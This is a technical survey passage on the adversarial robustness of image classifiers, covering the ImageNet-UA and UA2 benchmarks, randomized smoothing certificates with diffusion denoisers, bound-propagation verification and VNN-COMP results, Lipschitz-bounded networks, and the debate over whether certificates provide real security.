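Testing a defence against one new attack shows only how it handles that attack. ImageNet-UA, a benchmark from Kang and colleagues, tests several kinds of change that the defender has agreed not to train on. The original version had six attacks, including bending, fog and snow, each at six strengths. The score compares a model's accuracy with the best accuracy achieved by adversarial training against the same attack, so 100 means the model does as well as one trained against it.

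On 100 ImageNet categories, ordinary training gave an average score of 14.0 across the six unforeseen attacks. Adversarial training with an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255 raised that average to 42.3. Raising the training limit to 16/255 improved the score against ℓ∞ attacks from 72.1 to 89.1 but lowered the average on the unforeseen attacks to 37.5. Training with an ℓ2 limit gave the best average, 50.7. Norm-based training therefore helps against other attacks, but optimising too hard for one norm reduces that benefit.

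*Evaluating Robustness to Unforeseen Adversarial Attacks* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2024) added eighteen attacks to the benchmark. Each attack has adjustable variables, such as the brightness of every snowflake, and PGD searches over those variables instead of the pixels. Defenders must let the attacker compute gradients. The score, called UA2, is the average accuracy across eight core attacks at medium strength. The remaining eleven attacks are for tuning defences and for fuller tests. Kaufmann and colleagues ran a human study to check that people still recognise the pictures at medium strength.

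The results below come from the expanded edition of the original paper, *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, first posted in 2019). The last column gives each model's accuracy under the core attack that lowered it most.

| Model | Clean | PGD at 4/255 | UA2 | Worst core attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 ViT-large, no adversarial training | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% | 14.2% (snow) |
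| ViT-base, ℓ∞ training | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% | 8.1% (kaleidoscope) |
| ConvNeXt-base, ℓ∞ training | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3% | 2.5% (kaleidoscope) |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, no adversarial training | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% | 0.0% (JPEG) |
| ResNet-50, ℓ2 training | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% | 0.3% (kaleidoscope) |
| ResNet-50, ℓ∞ training | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% | 0.7% (kaleidoscope) |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% (kaleidoscope) |

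The kaleidoscope attack overlays coloured polygons on the picture, and the JPEG attack alters the image in its compressed form. DINOv2, a large general-purpose vision model, has the highest UA2 despite its weak result under PGD. Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that robustness to unforeseen attacks is different from robustness to norm-limited attacks and doesn't require it. The three ResNet-50 rows show that robustness to norm-limited attacks still helps, since adversarial training raised UA2 from 1.6% to at least 10.0%.

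UA2 overstates the robustness of every model in the table if the attacker can choose the method, because it gives all eight attacks equal weight and a real attacker would use the most effective one. DINOv2's accuracy against such an attacker is at most 14.2%, and could be lower if the attacker picks the best method for each image. The published attacks also stop being unforeseen once designers start tuning their defences against them, so a tester should keep at least one attack unpublished until the defence is final.

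## Certifying by randomized smoothing

A certificate from randomized smoothing covers every possible attack within a stated ℓ2 radius, whereas a score under attack covers only the attacks tested. The method works with networks of any size or design because it needs only their predictions on noisy copies of an image.

### The theorem and why it holds

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier f and build a smoothed classifier g from it. For an image x, g returns the label that f gives most often to x + z, where z is normal noise with standard deviation σ on every pixel value. Suppose f gives label A to these noisy copies with probability at least p_A, and any other label with probability at most p_B. Then g also returns A for every image whose ℓ2 distance from x is less than

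R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28. Testers usually set p_B to 1 − p_A, the highest probability any other label could have, and the radius becomes σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

The proof reduces to a one-dimensional problem. Noisy copies of the original image form a cloud around it, and those of the altered image form an identical cloud, shifted by the attacker's change δ. The noise is equally strong in every direction, so the two clouds differ only along the line that joins their centres. Along that line, they are overlapping bell curves with standard deviation σ and peaks ‖δ‖ apart.

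Suppose σ is 0.5 and label A covers 90% of the area under the first curve. The defender needs to know the smallest share of the second curve that A could cover. The height of the second curve relative to the first rises steadily in the direction of the attack, so A's share is smallest when A covers everything on the near side of a single cut-off and nothing beyond it. Any other arrangement with the same 90% would swap some area on the near side for area beyond the cut-off, where the second curve is relatively higher, and so give A a larger share of the second curve. For A to cover 90% of the first curve, the cut-off must lie 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64 from the original image.

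In this worst case, A's share of the second curve is Φ((0.64 − ‖δ‖)/0.5), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The share is 68% if the attacker moves the image by 0.4 and falls to 50% at 0.64, where the second peak reaches the cut-off. A therefore keeps its majority for any shift smaller than 0.64, regardless of the network's internals.

The worst case occurs for a simple weighted-sum classifier, so nobody can prove a larger radius from the vote shares alone. A particular network may be robust beyond that radius, but proving it would require knowing more about the network.

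A radius of 0.64 is small by the standards of the ℓ∞ tests. On CIFAR-10, it allows every pixel value to change by only 0.64/√3,072, or about 2.9/255. Covering the usual 8/255 requires a radius of 1.74, and at this noise level A would need more than 99.97% of the votes.

### From votes to a radius

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

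1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. Calculate a lower bound on p_A that is correct with probability at least 1 − α, where α is usually 0.001.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the candidate and the radius. Otherwise abstain.

The second step needs new copies because a label that came first in a small sample may have done so partly by luck. If the candidate gets 90,300 of the 100,000 votes, the lower bound is about 0.90 and the radius is 0.64 for σ = 0.5. With 9,030 of 10,000 votes, the bound falls to about 0.89 and the radius to 0.62, so a tenth of the computation gives nearly the same radius here. Jung and Szyller used the same procedure in November 2026, with 10,000 votes.

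The error rate applies to each image separately, so among 10,000 certificates, up to ten on average could have a radius that is too large. The proof also assumes perfectly random normal noise and exact arithmetic, which a real program only approximates. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) stress in *Position* that a certificate shows only that an answer is stable, and the answer may still be wrong.

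### How sampling caps the radius

Even a unanimous vote does not prove that p_A is 1. If all n votes go to the candidate, the lower bound is α^(1/n), so the radius cannot exceed

σ · Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

For σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001, the cap grows slowly with the number of votes.

| Votes, all for one label | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 |
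| 1,000,000 | 2.17 |

A classifier that gave every image the same label would be robust at any distance, but with 100,000 votes this procedure would certify it only up to a distance of 1.91. Certified accuracy therefore drops abruptly to zero at this limit, which depends on how many votes the tester collects and not on the network.

The cap can also be used to check published figures. Cohen and colleagues report 19% certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 2.0 and list the noise level as σ = 0.5. With their 100,000 votes, no image could be certified at 2.0 with that much noise, so the result must belong to their model with σ = 1.0.

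### Abstention in use

Certifying one image took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. A deployed system that only has to return a label can use fewer votes. It compares the two most common labels and abstains if chance could explain the lead. On ImageNet with 100 votes, a prediction took 0.15 seconds and the system abstained on 12% of ordinary images. It abstained on 4% with 1,000 votes and 1% with 10,000.

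An attacker can exploit this rule while staying within the certified radius. In the example above, a change of 0.6 could cut A's share of the votes to 53%. If all the other votes went to one label, A would need at least 67 votes out of 100 to pass the test at an error rate of 0.001, so the system would abstain more than 99% of the time. The certificate would still be correct, because it describes the result of an unlimited vote, in which 53% is a majority. A claim about a smoothed product should therefore state how many votes the product takes and whether an abstention counts as a failure. Abstaining is a failure for a car that must recognise a stop sign, whereas in a face-recognition login it only locks someone out.

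### Cleaning each noisy copy with a diffusion model

The theorem covers any base classifier, but the radii are useful only if the classifier classifies heavily noised images accurately, which ordinary networks do not. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) report that CIFAR-10 networks had a certified accuracy of 41.4% with training on noisy images and 0.8% without it, at σ = 0.5 and a radius of 0.5.

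*Denoised Smoothing* (2020) avoided retraining the classifier by training a separate network to remove the noise from each copy before the classifier labels it. The denoiser and the classifier together count as f, so the theorem applies unchanged. However, certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5 was only 33%, compared with 49% for Cohen and colleagues.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the custom denoiser with a publicly available diffusion model. Smoothing produces x + σz, whereas the diffusion model expects √α · x + √(1 − α) · z. Multiplying the first expression by √α makes the two match if

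σ² = (1 − α)/α.

The program finds the time step with this α and runs the denoising network at that step. Diffusion models use pixel values from −1 to 1, so σ = 0.5 on the usual 0 to 1 scale becomes 1.0. This gives α = 0.5, and the noise is about three times as strong as DiffPure's on CIFAR-10.

The diffusion model runs only once per noisy copy, because it can estimate the finished image directly at any time step. The usual many-step process mixes this estimate with new noise and repeats, which produces sharper pictures but adds details that may belong to another category. The one-step estimate is blurry but closer to the original, and classifiers label it more accurately. The new noise, rather than the number of steps, seems to cause the lower accuracy of the many-step process. When Carlini and colleagues tried an 18-step process without new noise, a WideResNet's accuracy on denoised CIFAR-10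 images rose from 64.0% to 73.0% at σ = 0.5. But that process runs the diffusion model 35 times per copy, which takes a lot of computation when each certificate needs thousands of copies.

Training the diffusion model on a full range of noise levels also helps. At σ = 0.5, a denoiser trained only on that level gave 60.1% accuracy, while one trained on the full range gave 72.3%.

Even one step per copy is slow. Carlini and colleagues processed 825 CIFAR-10 copies a second on an A100, so 100,000 votes for one image take about two minutes and the full test set takes two weeks. On ImageNet, they certified 1,000 images with 10,000 votes each.

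| Noise σ | No attack | Radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The zeros appear because sampling caps the certified radius at 0.80, 1.60 and 3.20 for the three noise levels. Papers usually quote the best figure in each column, but anyone deploying the classifier has to choose one noise level and accept all the figures in that row.

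### How this differs from purification tested by attack

DiffPure runs the same steps only once per query, and its robustness figures come from attacks. Gradient masking can inflate those figures but not a smoothing certificate, which is calculated without attacks. A poor denoiser lowers the vote shares and therefore shrinks the certified radii.

The certificate covers only the majority vote over many noisy copies of an image. A product that runs the same denoiser and classifier once per image has no certificate, so testers have to attack it like any other purifier. Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2025) did this in *Beyond Classification*, using DINOv2 on photographs of everyday objects with a perturbation limit of 3/255. With light noise, clean accuracy was 95.5%, but an attack that ignored the denoiser reduced accuracy to 2.2%. With heavy noise, the defence withstood every attack they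 tried, but clean accuracy fell from 94.9% to 80.6%. The robustness under heavy noise is provisional, because each of the 50 attack steps used a single noise draw instead of an average over many.

The two approaches can be compared on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, where both have been tested with a WideResNet-28-10 classifier. Carlini and colleagues certified 55.7% of images with the classifier as it was, and 63.8% after fine-tuning it on denoised images. Du and colleagues measured 70.00% accuracy for DiffPure under attack. The smoothed system may still be more robust, because its true robust accuracy is at least its certified figure, apart from the small sampling error, while DiffPure's is at most 70%.

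### Certified accuracies and the denoiser's errors

Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, improved the classifier's handling of imperfectly denoised images. The denoiser works by estimating the noise and subtracting it, so its output is

x + σ · (true noise − estimated noise).

Any error in denoising shifts the image away from those the classifier was trained on, and more noise makes the shift larger. Carlini and colleagues had already fine-tuned classifiers on images that were randomly noised and then denoised. To find harder cases, Hedayatnia and colleagues draw random noise, change it by one gradient step so that the denoised image misleads the classifier more, and train on the result. This changes only the base classifier, so the theorem still applies.

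For each radius, the table gives the best certified accuracy across noise levels and how much every pixel value can change at once within that radius.

| Dataset and ℓ2 radius | Every pixel value | Training on noise (2019) | Diffusion denoiser (2022) | Training on hard denoised images (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 1.2/255 | 61.0% | 79.3% | 69.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 2.3/255 | 43.0% | 65.5% | 62.8% |
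| CIFAR-10, 0.75 | 3.5/255 | 32.0% | 48.7% | 54.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 4.6/255 | 22.0% | 35.5% | 46.6% |
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 0.3/255 | 49% | 71.1% | 74% |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | 0.7/255 | 37% | 54.3% | 64% |
| ImageNet, 2.0 | 1.3/255 | 19% | 29.5% | 40% |
| ImageNet, 3.0 | 2.0/255 | 12% | 13.1% | 29% |

The 2025 figures come from 500 CIFAR-10 images and 100 ImageNet images. The 74% on ImageNet therefore has a margin of error of about nine points, and its lead over 71.1% is weak evidence of an improvement. The gains at larger radii are more convincing. The networks also differ between columns. On CIFAR-10, the 2022 system used a large classifier pretrained on millions of other photographs, while Hedayatnia and colleagues used a ResNet-110. When they fine-tuned the same ResNet-110 on random noise instead of hard cases, it reached 42.8% at a radius of 1.0, almost four points less than with their method.

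As the second column shows, a radius of 0.5 on ImageNet does not cover a change of one step out of 255 to every pixel value, while the usual attack limit is four steps. It does cover larger changes to a few pixels. Cohen and colleagues calculate that a radius of 1.0 allows changes of 80 steps in ten pixels or 8 steps in 1,000 pixels. They also argue that larger pictures can tolerate more noise before their content disappears, which would allow larger radii. Most later work, however, has used the same three noise levels for both datasets.

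Smoothing with normal noise is therefore a poor way to support an ℓ∞ claim. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) reran the diffusion-denoised system on CIFAR-10 and certified 7.3% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.75, just enough to cover an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Melis and colleagues certified 35.84% with a network trained for certification at 8/255.

### Noise chosen for each image

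The best noise level varies from image to image, but a system cannot simply choose it from the submitted image. The theorem assumes the same noise before and after the attack, and an attacker might alter the image so that the system chooses a different level. Sun and colleagues solve this with two smoothed classifiers. The first chooses a noise level by majority vote and certifies a radius within which its choice cannot change. The second labels the image at that level and certifies its own radius. The smaller of the two radii holds for the whole system. The two error rates add up, so each stage is allowed half the usual error rate of 0.001.

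Their CIFAR-10 results, with 10,000 votes, include Multiscale, an earlier method that also adapts the noise to the image.

| Radius | Fixed σ = 0.25 | Fixed σ = 0.5 | Fixed σ = 1.0 | Multiscale | Two smoothed classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.6% | 73.5% | 48.0% | 76.5% | 70.5% |
| 0.5 | 57.0% | 49.5% | 32.2% | 39.2% | 45.3% |
| 0.75 | 35.3% | 38.2% | 25.2% | 28.5% | 34.2% |
| 1.25 | 0% | 19.5% | 14.5% | 16.0% | 17.8% |
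| 1.75 | 0% | 0% | 7.3% | 7.9% | 8.8% |
| 2.5 | 0% | 0% | 2.2% | 2.3% | 3.1% |

The new method beats Multiscale at every radius above zero in the table. The case for it over fixed noise is weaker than Sun and colleagues suggest. A fixed σ of 0.5 does better at each listed radius up to 1.25, even though they fine-tuned the classifier in their own system but not the fixed-noise ones. The zero for σ = 0.5 at a radius of 1.75 arises partly because 10,000 votes cap the radius at 1.60, while 100,000 would raise the cap to 1.91. On ImageNet, a fixed σ of 0.5 is ahead up to a radius of 1.5, and a fixed σ of 1.0 is ahead at 2.0. The two-stage system best suits someone who needs a single product with some guarantee over a wide range of radii. It takes 22.6 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 14.1 for fixed noise.

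*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) adapts the denoising itself, starting from pure noise and using the submitted image to guide many denoising steps, much as the guided purifiers do. The proof borrows from differential privacy, which bounds how much the output of a random process can depend on its input. Each guided step uses a little information from the image, and the proof adds up these amounts to bound how far an attacker can shift the final answer. One way of guiding the steps improved both certified and clean accuracy on ImageNet.

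### Fewer network runs

Better statistical methods can greatly reduce the number of samples needed without weakening the guarantee. Lin and colleagues compared standard smoothing with a method by Voráček that uses confidence sequences, which are bounds that remain valid however often the program checks the vote count. The program can therefore stop sampling as soon as it has enough votes. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5, this method cut the time per image from 9.8 seconds to 1.2, with a certified accuracy of 40.9%, compared with 41.4% for standard sampling.

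Lin and colleagues' own method replaces the votes with a formula. It computes the network's scores for the clean image and assumes that the network behaves like a weighted sum near that image. From this it estimates how noise would spread the scores, then draws artificial votes from a distribution with a similar spread. The method takes 0.7 seconds per image, and Lin and colleagues report 81.1% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 for a network trained without noise.

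That figure should not count as certified accuracy. Real votes certified only 0.8% for a network trained the same way, and 100,000 real votes measure the true share to within about half a percentage point. The gap must therefore come from the formula. A weighted sum can describe a network very close to an image, but noise with σ = 0.5 moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 28 in the ℓ2 norm, half the distance from solid black to solid white. Lin and colleagues prove a limit on the error from switching to the easier distribution when the scores vary little, but their proof does not limit the error in the vote share used to compute the radius. Running PGD on their classifier with an ℓ2 limit of 0.5 would be a simple test of these certificates. Carlini and colleagues note that ordinary classifiers often have almost no accuracy left at that limit.

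### What proxy certificates give up

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, save computation by accepting a weaker guarantee. Their standard ImageNet procedure runs the network 2,000 times per image, 50 times to choose the label and 1,950 times to certify it. A proxy certificate keeps the first 50 runs but replaces the rest with a single run on a new noisy copy of the image. It approves the label if the network's score for that label exceeds a threshold.

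The operator sets the threshold beforehand with 200 to 500 unlabelled images of the kind the system will receive. The full procedure certifies some of these and rejects others, and only a rejected image can lead to a false approval. The operator picks the lowest threshold at which the proxy seldom approves rejected images. If false approvals are to stay below 5% under attack, the two-curve argument requires their rate on unattacked images to be at most

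Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ),

where r is the radius. For σ = 0.5, this is 2.7% at a radius of 0.14, 0.4% at 0.5 and 0.08% at 0.75. As a safety margin, the calculation adds one imaginary false approval, so n images cannot establish a rate below 1/(n + 1). A radius of 0.75 would need about 1,200 images, which explains why the proxy has no result there.

| Radius (ImageNet, ResNet-50) | Full certificate | Proxy certificate |
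|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 56.1% | 48.5% |
| 0.25 | 53.6% | 41.7% |
| 0.5 | 47.6% | 28.0% |
| 0.75 | 41.1% | no result |

A variant that uses up to 20,000 noisy copies of each calibration image reaches a radius of 0.75. With a larger model, it gave 38.9% of images a correct and approved label at that radius, compared with 59.8% for the full procedure.

The larger loss is that the proxy's approval guarantees less than a full certificate. A full certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong for any given image. The proxy limits false approvals to 5% on average over future images, but this limit doesn't apply to each image or category separately, so some categories may have a higher rate. The limit is also an average over possible calibration sets, so a single experiment can exceed it, and one measured 5.8%. The 5% is a share of all images received, not of those approved. At a radius of 0.5,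 where the proxy approved 29% of images, up to about one approval in six could therefore be false without breaking the guarantee. The measured rate at that radius was far lower, at 0.26% of all images.

The guarantee also assumes that an attacker alters ordinary images but does not select them. It does not cover an attacker who searches for images on which the proxy tends to fail and submits only those, or one who resubmits the same altered image until a new noise draw gets it approved. If the kind of image changes over time, the operator has to calibrate again.

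An operator can also check every image with the proxy first and run the full procedure only on those the proxy rejects. At a radius of 0.14, this took an average of 829 network runs per image instead of 2,000 and approved slightly more images than the full procedure alone, but it does not correct the proxy's false approvals. Zargarbashi and colleagues recommend proxy certificates for tasks that can tolerate a small share of mistakes, such as auditing large datasets and monitoring robustness.

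## Certifying by computed bounds, and what certificates leave out

Randomized smoothing needs only a network's outputs on noisy images, whereas a verifier uses the network's weights to calculate a range that must contain the scores of every permitted image. If the correct label scores highest everywhere in that range, the verifier certifies the image without sampling.

### An interval through two neurons

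Many networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Let x₁ and x₂ be the changes an attacker makes to two pixel values, each between −1 and 1, and suppose a small network computes

a = 2x₁ + x₂

b = 2x₁ − x₂

margin = ReLU(a) − ReLU(b) + 2.25.

The margin is the correct label's score minus the wrong label's, so the classifier's answer is correct as long as the margin is above zero. Without an attack, the margin is 2.25.

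Interval bound propagation carries the lowest and highest possible values through each step. Here a and b both lie between −3 and 3, so after the ReLU units they lie between 0 and 3. The lowest possible margin is then 0 − 3 + 2.25 = −0.75, which is negative, so the image gets no certificate.

The true minimum is 0.25, so the image is safe. The interval calculation combined ReLU(a) = 0 with ReLU(b) = 3, but no image produces both. To bring b to 3, the attacker must set x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, which makes a equal to 1. Separate intervals for a and b don't capture that both depend on the same pixels.

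The loss compounds with depth. Suppose a layer turns two numbers u and v into (u + v)/√2 and (u − v)/√2. Two such layers return exactly u and v, but the computed intervals double in width. After 20 layers they are 1,024 times too wide.

### Linear bounds and branch-and-bound

A linear relaxation keeps each bound as a formula in the pixel changes. Between −3 and 3, ReLU(b) never exceeds the straight line 0.5b + 1.5, and ReLU(a) never falls below αa for any slope α from 0 to 1. With α = 0.5,

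margin ≥ 0.5a − (0.5b + 1.5) + 2.25 = x₂ + 0.75 ≥ −0.25.

The bound improves because x₁ cancels out, but it also depends on the slope α. Setting α = 0 gives −0.75, no better than intervals, and α = 1 gives −1.75. CROWN is a widely used method for computing such linear bounds, and its extension α-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent.

The bound is still negative, so the verifier splits the problem according to the sign of b. If b is negative or zero, ReLU(b) is 0 and the margin is at least 2.25. If b is positive, ReLU(b) equals b exactly, and α = 1 gives

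margin ≥ a − b + 2.25 = 2x₂ + 2.25 ≥ 0.25.

The bound is positive in both cases, which proves the image safe. This method, called branch-and-bound, computes a bound for each case, drops the cases that are proved, and splits the rest again. If the search finds an image with a negative margin, that image is an adversarial example.

The number of cases can double with every neuron whose input may take either sign, so 30 such neurons can produce about a billion cases. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, note that the general verification problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. The difficulty also depends on how the network is written. A program called Relusplitter makes verification harder by rewriting a network to compute the same function with more neurons whose input may take either sign.

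### The verification competition

In the yearly competition VNN-COMP, verifiers receive a network and a set of permitted inputs, and try to find a proof or a counterexample within a time limit. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on 13 programs and 3,373 questions in the main track, which covers aircraft controllers, power grids and other uses as well as images. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound on a graphics processor, answered 3,164 questions correctly (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It also won the previous competition, when only seven programs finished (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Vibecheck, which two researchers created in two months with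 the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108 correct answers.

SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, provides a baseline for judging how much more complex methods add. It runs PGD and then computes linear bounds, without any splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs, 27% as many. Some of that gap may come from hardware, since SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor.

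The 94% is not a certified accuracy, because designers of several image benchmarks had removed images that were easy to prove or to attack. A network's presence in the competition also doesn't mean that anyone can verify it. The largest image classifier, VGG-16, has 138 million parameters, but it appeared in only 18 questions, some of which let the attacker change only one pixel. The evidence is better for networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, which accounted for 400 questions. The winner missed only 209 questions in the whole track, so it must have answered at least 191 of those 400.

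Kaulen contributed six networks of seven layers each, four of them for CIFAR-10. The networks were trained for verification with a method that includes interval bounds in the loss, and Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each.

| Network and ℓ∞ limit | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
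| Wide, 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| Standard width, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| Wide, 8/255 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

At 2/255, either network could be more robust, because some images remain undecided. The true figure is between 66.0% and 72.6% for the standard network and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wide one. Across all six networks, the 2,994 undecided images alone took about 35 days of computing.

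### Lipschitz-bounded networks

A cheaper route is to limit how fast the margin can change. If a change of length d in the image alters the margin by at most K × d, then K is a Lipschitz bound, and the certified radius is

margin / K.

With several labels, the radius is the smallest of those computed for each wrong label. Multiplying the layers' bounds gives a valid but often loose K. In the two-neuron network, the layers have bounds of 2√2 and √2, so K = 4. The certified ℓ2 radius is therefore 2.25/4 = 0.56, although the nearest image with a margin of zero is 1.26 away.

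Designers therefore build networks from layers that each have a Lipschitz bound of exactly 1, chosen so that the product of the bounds overestimates the network's true Lipschitz constant as little as possible. They mainly use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. The layer that made the intervals grow by √2 is orthogonal, so a stack of any number of these layers has a Lipschitz bound of exactly 1.

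Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled this approach to two billion parameters. Their updates keep the matrices orthogonal, and they replace the usual sliding filters with shifts of the picture by one position. They prove that a filter acting on a single channel preserves every distance only if it is such a shift, possibly with a change of sign. On ImageNet, their largest network has a certified accuracy of 22.4% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.0, compared with 14.2% for the earlier Lipschitz network they list. A version trained for a radius of 36/255 reaches 41.2%. That radius is the ℓ2 length of the whole change, about 0.14. Spread evenly over an ImageNet picture, it allows a change of only about 0.1/255 to every value.

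### Guarantee, cost and scale

VNN-COMP does not include smoothing or Lipschitz-bounded networks, so the comparison has to draw on separate tests.

| | Branch-and-bound | Lipschitz-bounded network | Randomized smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | Certain, if the program is correct | Certain, if the program is correct | Usually at most a 0.1% chance of error per image |
| Usual norm | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ2 |
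| Work per image | Seconds to more than 1,000 seconds | One run of the network | Usually 10,000 to 100,000 runs |
| Networks | A few million parameters, preferably trained for it | Special designs, up to two billion parameters | Any design and size |
| Example | 35.49% on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ = 8/255 | 22.4% on ImageNet at ℓ2 = 1.0 | 54.3% on ImageNet at ℓ2 = 1.0 |

Smoothing certifies far more ImageNet images than Lipschitz networks do. It also leads on CIFAR-10, where smoothing with a diffusion denoiser certified 65.5% of images at a radius of 0.5, while the best LipNeXt network certifies 55.8% at a smaller radius of 0.42. But only Lipschitz networks are fast enough to certify every image a busy service receives.

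Hu and colleagues also argue that a 0.1% error rate makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses. Lowering the rate often doesn't require the many extra noisy copies they say it does. For an image with 90,300 of 100,000 votes and σ = 0.5, cutting the permitted error rate from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces the radius only from 0.641 to 0.637. The amount of computation smoothing needs is a better argument against it.

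### Whether a certificate makes a system secure

In a 2025 position paper, Cullen and colleagues argue that certified defences may currently provide more "security theater" than security. Mangal and colleagues had defended certificates two years earlier, and devoted much of their argument to answering the same objections.

A certificate covers one image, but a deployed classifier receives images that nobody has certified. Mangal and colleagues prove that, for new images from the same source as the test images, expected accuracy under any attack within the limit is at least the expected certified accuracy. For the standard-width network at 8/255, the estimate of this lower bound is 35.49%, with a margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points. The theorem assumes that no permitted change alters the correct label. This can fail at large radii, as with the distant speed-limit sign. The theorem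 also does not apply if the images in use come from a different source.

The restriction to one norm is harder to answer, because although a certificate in one norm implies one in another, the radius can shrink drastically. A proof at ℓ∞ = 8/255 guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 0.031, since an attacker limited by ℓ2 can put the whole change into one pixel value. Cullen and colleagues also point to rotations and shifts, but verifiers can handle some of these by bounding the angle or distance instead of the pixels. One VNN-COMP benchmark covers camera movements, but its examples are only 0.01 mm and 0.00025°, so it shows that the approach can work without offering practical protection.

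The position paper's central objection is that a certificate does not reveal an attack, because a wrong answer can also be certified. Suppose an attacker alters a picture of a cat by a distance of 0.5, and the classifier labels the altered picture "truck" with a certified radius of 0.3. The certificate is correct, since every image within 0.3 of the altered picture is also labelled "truck", but the original picture lies outside that radius.

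Mangal and colleagues describe a rule for this case that accepts an answer only if its certified radius is at least as large as the attacker's limit. The original image then lies inside the certified region and must receive the same label. The system still cannot detect whether an attack took place, but if one did, it did not change the answer.

The LipNeXt results show how much this rule would achieve. The largest CIFAR-10 network has a clean accuracy of 92.7%, and certified accuracies of 81.7% at a radius of 36/255 and 68.6% at 72/255. If attackers can move an image by at most 36/255 and the system accepts only answers certified to that distance, it would accept a wrong answer for at most 7.3% of images, the error rate without an attack. An attacker could still cause rejections by moving images towards a boundary. But moving an image by 36/255 reduces its certified radius by at most that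 much, so at least the 68.6% of images correctly certified at 72/255 would keep an accepted, correct answer.

The certified guarantee does not hold against an attacker who exceeds the limit, and Cullen and colleagues are right that the certificate cannot be used to detect when that happens. They also note that published radii can guide an attacker's search, and recommend showing them only to trusted users. That is sensible for an online service, but a white-box attacker can compute the radii anyway. Knowing the radii does not make an adversarial example possible inside a certified region.

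Certified radii are also small compared with real threats. A 5×5 patch on a CIFAR-10 image can produce an ℓ2 change of up to 8.7, about 20 times the largest radius in the LipNeXt tests on that dataset. Cullen and colleagues note that imperceptible attacks often remain possible outside the certified region. Mangal and colleagues treat norm robustness as a minimum requirement because they consider a classifier that fails under invisible changes unfit for security-critical use. They also argue that accuracy and provable robustness need not conflict, because a perfectly accurate, smoothly varying classifier exists whenever the categories are far enough apart. However, training may not find such a classifier, and the 57% clean accuracy at 8/255 suggests that current methods are far from it.

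The strongest argument for certificates is that no future attack can lower the accuracy they certify. DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by more than 20 points as attacks improved, whereas the certified 35.49% can only rise, as verifiers settle the undecided images. Cullen and colleagues reply that even a real improvement can do harm if the word "guarantee" leads operators to neglect other protections. They support this with an analogy to privacy guarantees, not a study of people who use certified classifiers, so their argument is a reasonable warning about how to describe certificates but weak evidence against using them.

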